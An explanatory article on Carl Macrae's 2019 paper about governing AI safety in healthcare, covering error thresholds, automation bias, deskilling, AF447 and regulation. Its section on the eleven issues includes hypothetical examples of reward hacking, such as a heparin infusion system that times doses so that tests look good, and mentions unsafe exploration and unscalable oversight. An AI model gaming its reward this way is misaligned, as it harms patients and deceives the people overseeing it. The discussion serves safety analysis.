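# Carl Macrae's "Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare" (2019)

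## The paper and the review it answered

*Governing the safety of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2019) is a four-page viewpoint by Carl Macrae, who studies organisational safety at the University of Nottingham. Macrae argues that the safety of medical AI depends on the people and organisations that build and use it as well as on the algorithm, and that governing it requires dealing with all of them together. Macrae is describing a sociotechnical system, which consists of a technology and the people, routines and organisations that build, use and oversee it. The paper reports no data of its own. It responds to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), a review of machine learning's risks to patients by Challen, Denny and colleagues, which the same journal, *BMJ Quality & Safety*, had published three months earlier.

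The journal received Macrae's paper on 21 February 2019 and published it online on 12 April, after peer review and a revision. It is on pages 495 to 498 of volume 28, issue 6.

Macrae came to the subject from the study of accidents and near-accidents. According to the University of Nottingham (2023), he studies how organisations in fields such as healthcare and transport investigate disruptive events and learn from them. His book *Close Calls* is about civil aviation, where organisations draw crucial insights from near misses, as Downer (2017) wrote in a *Book Review*. His best-known proposal in healthcare is for independent safety investigations, which aim to explain adverse events and prevent a repeat without assigning blame. He and the psychologist Charles Vincent made the case for them in *Learning from failure* (Macrae and Vincent, 2014). A parliamentary committee took up the question,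 and England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch began work in 2017. It has since become the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), a fully independent agency, as Crompton, Waring and colleagues (2024) recount in *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?* Throughout the viewpoint on AI, Macrae asks what an investigator would need to know to explain a failure after it happened.

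### Training, prediction and error

Much of the older decision-support software in hospitals follows rules that people wrote, such as warning against one drug if the patient takes another. Machine learning uses examples instead. Developers give an algorithm a large set of past cases, called training data, usually with the right answer attached to each. The algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers well. The result is a model that makes predictions about new cases. In Macrae's example, the case is a photograph of a mole and the prediction is "malignant melanoma" or "benign".

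Such a prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless mole that the model classes as malignant, and a false negative is a melanoma that it classes as benign. Many models output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as malignant. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cancers but more healthy people sent for biopsy, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the model separates benign from malignant cases perfectly.

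A fixed algorithm stops learning when its developers finish training it, while an adaptive algorithm keeps learning in use and so changes its behaviour. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021) sets out a plan for updating a fixed model that emergency doctors use for suspected heart attacks. It explains that a model derived from one sample in one period is likely to get worse because patients and diagnostic technology change, and because using the model alters the relation between measurements and outcomes that it depends on. An adaptive algorithm could in principle keep up with these changes, but it may then behave differently a few months after a hospital has tested it.

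### The eleven issues

Challen's group consisted of modellers at the University of Exeter, clinicians at a hospital trust in Somerset and a medical informatics researcher at Vanderbilt University. They wanted to help clinical safety staff appraise AI research critically and to tell developers which safety questions they would have to answer. They sorted the issues by when they expected each kind of system to arrive, starting with diagnostic classifiers, then systems that recommend treatment, and much later autonomous systems that learn continuously.

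| Time band | Issue | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Distributional shift | The training data do not match the cases the model meets in use |
| Short term | Insensitivity to impact | The predictions ignore how much harm each kind of error would do |
| Short term | Opacity ("black box decision making") | Nobody can inspect or interpret the basis of a prediction |
| Short term | Unsafe failure mode | The system outputs a prediction despite low confidence or missing information |
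| Medium term | Automation complacency | Clinicians give predictions more weight than they deserve |
| Medium term | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | A model trained on old records cannot adapt to a sudden change, such as the withdrawal of a drug |
| Medium term | Self-fulfilling prediction | A poor prognosis leads to palliative care, and the outcome then confirms the prognosis |
| Long term | Negative side effects | The system meets a narrow target and does damage outside it |
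| Long term | Reward hacking | The system achieves a proxy for the goal and misses the goal |
| Long term | Unsafe exploration | The system tries dangerous actions in the course of learning |
| Long term | Unscalable oversight | Monitoring the system takes more time than anyone can give |

The four long-term issues come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The remaining problem, distributional shift, can cause harm without an autonomous robot, and Challen and colleagues listed it first among the short-term issues.

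Their main example of distributional shift is a set of models that predict acute kidney injury from health records. Davis and colleagues, whom they cite, followed such models over time and found that false positives rose as kidney injury became less common. The models had learnt from a period of higher risk and kept predicting it. The mismatch can also exist from the start. The reviewers expected that a skin cancer model trained on photographs of lesions biopsied in a clinic might do worse at screening the general population, where lesions look different and most people have a lower risk, but they had no test of this. An eye-disease system worked well on scans from one make of machine and badly on scans from another until its developers added a step to correct for the difference. Not every change of setting reduces performance. A sepsis detector in the review, trained on intensive-care patients,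 maintained its performance when researchers tried it in a community hospital.

Later work complicates the picture of patients changing while the model stays the same. *Validation is not enough* (2026), which followed clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration, the match between predicted risks and the rates at which patients actually fall ill, often drifted early. The usual performance measure did not reveal this because the models could still rank patients by risk acceptably well. The drift was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and other signs of changed working routines than with changes in the patient population. These associations do not prove that routines caused the drift, but they make it plausible that a hospital can cause distributional shift by changing how its staff record data.

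Insensitivity to impact depends on what developers train a model to optimise. Challen and colleagues cite a comparison of a skin-cancer model with expert dermatologists. Both had difficulty telling benign from malignant pigmented lesions, but the dermatologists erred on the side of caution and over-diagnosed malignancy. This lowered their apparent accuracy, but it is what a patient would want. A model trained only for accuracy has no such tendency towards caution, because a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy lower its accuracy equally.

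A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a lesion is malignant, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Flagging the lesion is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the same as saying

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both errors count as equally bad, the threshold for a biopsy is 50%. If a missed melanoma counts as twenty times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold falls to 1/21, or just under 5%. So two models that both estimate a patient's risk at 10% would make opposite recommendations if someone had weighted the errors differently in each. The reviewers propose training models to account for how bad each error is, but they do not discuss who should decide that.

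In an unsafe failure mode, a system gives an answer without a good basis for it. For example, software might return "low risk" even though some of a patient's test results are missing. Without an indication of confidence, the doctor cannot tell this "low risk" from a well-founded one. Challen and colleagues recommend that systems fail safe, meaning without causing harm, by refusing to predict when confidence is low. But some algorithms produce no estimate of confidence, and distributional shift can lead a model to make wrong predictions with high confidence, which this rule would not block. The reviewers therefore also suggest that a system refuse to predict when it detects that an input is unlike its training data, though they note that machine learning systems can be poor at recognising such changes.

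The reviewers had to invent their cases for the long-term issues. They started from real research on dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, by reinforcement learning. In this method, an algorithm learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. The reviewers imagined an automated infusion whose reward depends on the blood test of clotting time that doctors use to check heparin's effect. The system might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test, so that every measurement looks good while the patient's clotting is out of control between tests. This is reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues illustrate with a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. The infusion system could also explore unsafely by trying dangerously large doses to learn their effects. In 2019 Challen and colleagues called these problems "merely theoretical in medicine",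 but noted that researchers had already observed them in test environments.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations to a human user typically have limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control something directly. In a hospital, that limit depends on the user still weighing the recommendations.

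Two concepts from human factors research describe how this check can fail. Automation bias is accepting an automated system's advice and ceasing to look for other evidence, as when a radiologist reads "benign" on the screen and looks no further. According to the review, this effect is strongest when the system labels a case normal. Automation complacency is failing to catch an automated system's errors because it has usually been reliable, as when a radiologist stops checking its output after months without a mistake. Complacency is worst when people are doing several tasks at once or nearing the end of a shift.

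Automation complacency and automation bias overlap. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observed that researchers had usually studied the two separately, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. In this model, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Challen and colleagues define the terms separately but discuss both under "automation complacency". Their example, a busy clinician who stops considering alternatives once a usually dependable system agrees with the diagnosis, has elements of both.

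Automation bias also leads clinicians to make errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software gave no prompt (*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, 2026).

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the size of the effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but was far from enough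 to prevent it. However, the AI was simulated, and few hospitals would keep using a tool that was wrong in twelve cases out of forty.

A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help and detected no systematic difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it provides little evidence about cases where the advice is wrong, which Dratsch and colleagues isolated. A tool may well help on average and still mislead in particular cases. Both effects appear in the title of a recent study in which physicians diagnosed cases with AI help, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

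Macrae uses the term "automation complacency" once, when summarising the review, and never mentions automation bias. His own worry is that clinicians may gradually lose the skills they no longer practise.

### What Macrae found missing

Macrae disputes none of the eleven issues. He calls the review important and timely, and describes its subject as the technological sources of risk. That description is slightly unfair to Challen and colleagues, who also included over-reliance by clinicians. They ended with fourteen quality-control questions, including how a system will be monitored over time and how clinicians will learn how certain a prediction is. They said that detailed remedies were too large a topic for their article. They wanted diagnostic systems to face the same scrutiny as a new laboratory screening test, ideally in a randomised trial. Such a trial would test a system together with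 the staff and routines of the hospital that runs it, though the result may not apply to a hospital that works differently.

But most of the fourteen questions concern the system, its data or its outputs. A hospital could get satisfactory answers to all of them from a supplier and still not know who had decided how cautious the model should be, or whether its own staff could cope when the model gave no prediction. Macrae wanted a framework for research and governance that included the technical issues but extended well beyond them. It would cover the work of defining, developing, testing and deploying models and the data behind them, as well as the organisations in which the tools "will sometimes fail".

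## Why the algorithm alone does not settle safety

Macrae bases his case for this wider framework on three problems that Challen and colleagues had treated mainly as properties of a model: how cautious its predictions are, how fully anyone can explain them, and what it does when it has no reliable answer. He argues that all three depend on decisions and skills outside the model.

### Who decides how cautious a model is

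Challen and colleagues wanted diagnostic models to "err on the side of caution", as dermatologists do. A model can do this only if someone has decided, deliberately or not, how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Macrae calls this the asymmetric cost ratio. It sets the probability threshold for flagging a lesion at C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the penalty for a false alarm and C_FN the penalty for a missed cancer. This formula assumes that correct decisions carry no penalty and that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

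Take an invented example in which a model scores 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are malignant.

| Cost of a missed cancer : cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 20% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 135 |
| 19:1 | 5% | 48 | 2 | 190 | 238 |

Both rows use the same model. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% catches eight more cancers but refers 95 more healthy people, about twelve for each extra cancer. That is worthwhile for someone who thinks a missed cancer is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm but not for someone who thinks it is four times as bad, and more data on the model's accuracy would not settle their disagreement.

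Suppose that the clinic's specialists can review only 150 referrals. At the 20% threshold, they can see every flagged patient. At the 5% threshold, 88 patients are left over. If the clinic takes patients in order of arrival, it will on average find about 30 of the 48 flagged cancers, ten fewer than at the 20% threshold, while the other 18 wait. If it takes the highest scores first, it will find slightly more than 40, but the software must pass on the scores and staff must order the queue by them.

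The rule goes wrong here because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful, when each false alarm in a full clinic also delays another patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, make the same point about referral capacity. A technically correct recommendation can still cause harm if the threshold behind it produces more referrals than a service can handle. They also cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, so users may gradually learn to ignore a very cautious model.

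Macrae would therefore ask how the developers defined the ratio and who agreed to it. He also wants to know what evidence they used, which stakeholders took part and on what basis, and whether the balance of errors suits the working arrangements and safety controls where the tool will be used. He adds that investigators will need the same answers when AI is involved in an adverse event.

Developers can sometimes set a ratio without knowing it. Challen and colleagues note that machine learning works best with roughly equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases, a balance that is uncommon in medicine. Developers may rebalance their data to achieve it, but the model will then over-diagnose the rare disease unless they correct for the change. Suppose that a model trained on half malignant and half benign lesions gives a lesion a score of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. In the invented clinic, benign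 lesions outnumber malignant ones by 19 to 1, so if rebalancing changed only the mix of cases, the real odds are 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. A developer who rebalanced the data and left the cut-off at 50% would have adopted the 19:1 ratio without discussing it with anyone.

### Explaining a failure without reading the network

An investigator could discover that mistake from a record of how the developers prepared their data, without understanding the model's internal workings. Macrae accepts that a deep neural network is opaque, because it stores what it has learnt as weights spread over a network and not as reasoning that a person could follow. His main answer is that investigators can still examine the design decisions, requirements, training and input data that shaped the model, as long as its developers documented them.

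Macrae compares this with the investigation of clinical accidents. When a doctor makes a mistake, investigators ask what information the doctor had at key points, what constrained the doctor's thinking, whether there were gaps in knowledge or training, and how others supervised or checked the decision. Macrae notes that they do not currently study the doctor's neurons.

Challen and colleagues tell a story, possibly a legend, that fits this approach well. The US army trained a system to pick out photographs of armoured vehicles hidden among trees. It did well on one set of photographs and no better than chance on the next. In the first set, all the photographs with vehicles were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the system had learnt to recognise the weather. The explanation lies entirely in the training data, but an investigator with a complete record of that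 data would still have to work out which feature to suspect.

The analogy is weaker where investigators depend on talking to people. They can ask a doctor what she noticed, what she thought was wrong with the patient and why she did not call a colleague. Her memory may be unreliable, but her answers give them leads to check against the notes and other witnesses. An image classifier cannot give such an account. A language model will produce one on request, but Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a comparison of medicine with aviation, that its justifications may not reflect valid reasoning.

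In other ways a model is easier to investigate than a doctor. Investigators can rerun a stored model on the original inputs, whereas they cannot have a doctor reassess the same patient with no knowledge of the outcome. They can also change one input at a time and see what alters the prediction. If a model rated a patient's risk of sepsis as low while a blood result was missing, they can add the result and see whether the rating changes. They can run the model on data from a thousand similar patients to learn whether the failure was isolated. Challen and colleagues recommend a similar analysis of how a model responds to changing inputs to detect bias in opaque models.

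All this requires someone to have kept the exact version of the model and the exact inputs it received, which is one reason for the event recorders Macrae proposes. For an adaptive algorithm, it means keeping a copy of the model as it was at the time of the decision. Current records are often inadequate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices approved in the United States, which found that 44.9% had received software updates. They also report that links between software versions and later adverse events are incomplete, so an investigator may not be able to tell which model to rerun.

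Macrae concedes that some kinds of machine learning, even when well documented, may be unsuitable for safety-critical uses because of their irreducible opacity or their need for large amounts of past data, which suits a largely stable world. The opacity matters because explaining one failure is easier than predicting the next. Investigators might find that a model missed a melanoma because its training data included few patients with similar skin, and still not know what other photographs it would misread. Hospitals accept comparable uncertainty about doctors, but a doctor's errors affect that doctor's patients, whereas failures in widely used software, as Macrae notes, can quickly affect large numbers of people. He gives no test for deciding which methods are too opaque to use.

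### Handing the case back

Challen and colleagues proposed that a system should fail safe by declining to make a prediction when it would be unreliable. Macrae replies that failing safe is a property of the whole work system. If a tool declines, a clinician has to take over and may have lost the ability to do a task that the tool now routinely does. He thinks handing work back to a deskilled clinician is unlikely to be safe. The cases the tool hands back are also likely to be difficult, with poor images, missing data or unusual patients, and the clinician will have had little recent practice even on easy ones.

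Macrae's example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their normal protections against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, although the speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds.

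Macrae attributes the disaster partly to the disconnection and partly to the crew's limited experience of recovering manually from high-altitude upsets, which he links to "broader deskilling across the industry". He cites a magazine article for this. The official investigation, by the BEA, supports him on the disconnection and the crew's inexperience. Neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, which summarizes the BEA's findings. The BEA also found that pilots had minimal exposure to stalls when they qualified on an aircraft type and none in recurrent training.

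The evidence for deskilling is weaker, because the pilots were never taught the skill they lacked. Ong and colleagues call this "never skilling" and treat it as a separate danger for young clinicians who train with AI from the start. However, the BEA cites an internal Air France safety review that found some pilots' flying abilities poor and mentioned a "loss of good sense and general aeronautical knowledge", which is closer to what Macrae meant by deskilling.

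Other findings support his broader claim about work systems. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell too low for the system to treat its readings as valid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he apparently responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had already known that the probes could ice up. They considered the risk mitigated partly because crews had a procedure for lost airspeed readings, and they failed to recognise that crews repeatedly did not apply it.

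In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. The court held that the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training (Airways, *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*). Airbus (2026) announced a further appeal and pointed out that the public prosecutor had argued for a different outcome.

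### Evidence of deskilling among clinicians

Macrae cited no clinical data on deskilling in 2019. The most direct evidence since then comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. A trial there switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

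The share of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the association. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

The study's design does not rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean. *Augmentation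 or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible causes.

Another result makes the drop harder to interpret. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% doctors achieved before they had the software, though this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. But a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the lower rates in both groups.

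A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more was 28.3% before they used AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Among inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjustment for differences between patients, the last was no better or worse than the first. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate three-year study, also called that study's results reassuring. However, Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may improve over such long periods for reasons unrelated to AI. Their result for experienced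 doctors is also compatible with a modest decline (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12).

The two studies may both be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is gone. That would offer little reassurance in the case that worries Macrae, where a tool remains in daily use and only occasionally gives no answer. The Polish conditions are closer to his case, but the doctors knew in advance that they would be working without AI, and they saw ordinary patients rather than ones the software could not handle.

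The evidence so far makes deskilling a plausible risk that hospitals should measure, but does not establish it as a general effect of medical AI. Macrae asked for "targeted strategies" to maintain clinicians' expertise but did not describe any. Ong and colleagues take several from aviation, where airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload low. They propose a minimum amount of unaided practice for clinicians, regular measurement of how well they perform without AI, and unannounced breaks from using it. They also note that automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them, whereas it remains unclear whether developers can build generative AI that keeps within comparable limits.

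### The clinician as a safeguard

A clinician may also have to correct a tool that gives a confident wrong answer. In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that health systems cannot rely on clinicians to do this. In their example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who overrides it has to document and justify the decision, and is liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right. US and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this shifts responsibility from developers to doctors, and relies on the "fragile assumption" that busy clinicians can reliably detect the errors of complex systems. The aviation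 authorities placed similar confidence in a procedure that crews did not follow.

Controlled research on automation bias gives the objection some support. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly protect them, so technical remedies for opacity may not make clinicians better at catching errors.

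In routine care at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, reviewers judged that a language model had made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. More than half of those recommendations (67) appeared in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that its investigators attributed to the tool. Clinicians evidently let many bad recommendations through without a measurable increase in harm, perhaps because few such recommendations cause injury within two weeks or because the tool's good advice compensated for them.

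Human review can still be useful. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for it to protect patients: clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The specialist in the thyroid example has the authority to overrule the tool, but may have neither the time nor the information to judge when to do so. A hospital can check how well its own arrangements work by monitoring, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest, how often clinicians follow erroneous advice, how often they override the system and how long they take to verify its advice.

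## What the paper proposed and where it stands in 2026

Macrae made four proposals. AI systems should undergo rigorous testing and have a published safety case before anyone uses them in patient care. They should contain event recorders. Regulators and health services should change their rules and institutions so that people can share safety data and investigate failures. Because some algorithms keep learning, governance should also be able to adapt. He set out the proposals in about a paragraph and did not say which body should carry them out, under what law or at whose expense.

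Macrae also named four lines of research: mapping the risks AI brings to different areas of healthcare; developing methods to analyse those risks; studying the views of patients, practitioners and the public; and identifying which practical regulatory mechanisms would work best.

The closest British counterpart to this programme is the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set it up in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more monitoring of products after they go on sale, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.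 The respondents were not a random sample.

The Commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its main recommendations are staged authorisation of new AI models, continuous monitoring in use, safety information that the public can search, and stronger powers for the MHRA (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Acceptance does not change the law. In its press release, the government commits the UK "to developing" a new approach to regulating AI devices (quoted in Bone, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, 2026).

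Measures resembling all four of Macrae's proposals now exist or are planned somewhere, though the resemblance is no evidence that his paper prompted them.

| Macrae's proposal | In force | Planned or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and a published safety case before use | England requires safety cases for health IT, but not their publication | UK: staged authorisation and searchable safety information |
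| Event recorders | UK device law has no general logging duty | EU: logging duties for many AI medical devices from August 2028 |
| Shared data and investigation | UK manufacturers must report serious incidents, and HSSIB can investigate | UK: better incident reporting and stronger MHRA powers |
| Governance that adapts | US: developers can get approval for future changes in advance | UK: a similar route for changes, and continuous monitoring |

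### A safety case before first use

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Macrae wanted it to cover how developers built the system and how an organisation would use it.

For the invented skin clinic with the 5% threshold, the overall claim might be that version 2.1 of the model is acceptably safe to use there for sorting adults' skin lesions into those that need a specialist and those that do not, based on photographs taken by the clinic's nurses. Several smaller claims would have to support it.

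| Claim | Evidence from the developer | Evidence from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The balance of errors is acceptable | A record of who chose the 19:1 cost ratio, and why | Agreement from its dermatologists and patient representatives |
| The model works on these patients | Results on new images, broken down by skin tone and camera | A trial run on past cases with known diagnoses |
| The clinic can act on the results | Expected referrals: 238 per 1,000 lesions | Specialist appointments for those patients: 150 |
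| A competent person takes over when the model declines | How often it declines, and on what kinds of image | A named dermatologist who regularly works without it |
| Staff would notice a failure | Logs and a plan for withdrawing a faulty version | Follow-up of patients whose lesions the model classed as benign |

This safety case fails because the clinic is 88 appointments short. The developer could have done everything right and still not know that. The clinic would learn of the shortage before any patient had waited too long, and would have to find more appointments, agree a different threshold or go without the tool.

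England already requires something close to this. Two NHS standards apply to health IT systems. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation deploying the system. Each requires a hazard log, a clinician responsible for safety and a clinical safety case report, so together they cover both sets of evidence. Neither requires publication. The manufacturer gives its report to the customer, and the hospital approves its own. Patients, researchers and other hospitals considering the same product have to ask to see the reports.

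The main difficulty with safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Publishing safety cases partly addresses this, since outsiders can look for the gaps, but it may also tempt a supplier to write them to suit its lawyers and sales staff.

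Under the National Commission's staged authorisation, new models would start under close supervision and tight limits, like learner drivers with L-plates, and would get fuller authorisation if they performed well in practice. HTN reports that the early stages could involve partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready. Macrae wanted developers and hospitals to explain how they had managed the risks before a system was used in patient care, whereas the Commission's scheme would collect some of the evidence during that care. The two approaches are compatible if a model needs a safety case for its supervised stage and a fuller one afterwards. Without the initial safety case, early access could become a way of testing on patients. At the Commission's March meeting, members said that early-access proposals should not reduce manufacturers' responsibility to demonstrate safety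 and performance (MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026)).

### What an event recorder would have to keep

Macrae asked for the equivalent of an airliner's "black box" recorder to capture data related to safety events, but he did not specify which data. For the skin clinic, a useful record would contain the photograph, the model version, its score, the threshold in use, what the screen displayed and what the nurse or doctor did next. The last two items matter as much as the score. In the AF447 investigation, the BEA could match the stall warnings to the copilot's control inputs because the recorders had stored both.

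Aviation is an easier case, however, because a crash is noticed immediately, so a flight data recorder can overwrite old data after about 25 hours. A missed melanoma looks like any other benign result at the time, and may not be discovered until the patient returns a year later with a larger lesion. A medical recorder that stored only obvious failures would therefore miss many of the important ones. It has to keep every case for a long time, which means a large store of identifiable patient data that somebody must protect and pay for.

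The EU has gone furthest towards a legal duty. Article 12 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system performs. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In medicine, high-risk systems include AI in devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. A 2026 amending regulation postponed the requirements for AI in such products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients, now apply from 2 December 2027.

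The Act does not list the data that a medical device must log, and a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs to give an investigator looking into the melanoma that came back after a year. The logging duty also may not apply to medical devices, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where these requirements do not apply directly.

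The UK's medical device regulations contain no equivalent article. The National Commission recommends more regular reporting on how devices perform, which would help a regulator see that a model is getting worse. But an investigator trying to explain what happened to one patient would still need the record of that patient's case.

### Sharing data and investigating failures

A single hospital may never see enough failures to recognise a pattern. Suppose a software fault harms one patient in 5,000 and each hospital uses the tool on 1,000 patients a year. One hospital will see a case about every five years and probably treat it as bad luck, while fifty hospitals that pool their reports will see about ten a year. Macrae wanted new rules, institutions and "social agreements" that would let people openly share, investigate and systematically analyse such information.

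Parts of this already exist in the UK. Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days at most. Clinicians and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but many clinicians do not know that it covers AI devices, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. This law firm's summary of the call for evidence also reports wide support for a centralised reporting system. Respondents also complained of underreporting and inconsistent reports (HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). The Commission recommends improving the scheme and creating processes for manufacturers to report falling performance and emerging risks, which would reveal some problems before they cause a serious incident.

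Better reporting forms will not solve everything, because clinicians can report that an AI tool contributed to an error only if they suspect it did. A doctor who accepts a tool's incorrect "benign" result has no reason to report it at the time, and whoever later diagnoses the cancer may not know that software was involved.

Some widely used AI also falls outside the device rules. AI scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Under MHRA guidance, products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not currently medical devices. If a scribe leaves an allergy out of the notes, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. The manufacturer's duty to report serious incidents would not apply, because it covers only devices. The NHS safety standards can still apply, since a scribe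 is a health IT system.

HSSIB can investigate such tools because its remit covers risks to patients in healthcare, whatever the legal status of the software. It recently opened an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, cited this as a technology whose use is accelerating while its safety implications are "not fully understood". The investigation is close to Macrae's idea of an independent body examining a tool together with the people who use it, before a major disaster.

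In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates health and care providers in England. The government accepted this, but the move requires legislation. Although HSSIB would remain a distinct branch under the review's proposal, hospital staff would be confiding in part of an organisation that can take action against their employer.

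### Blame and disclosure

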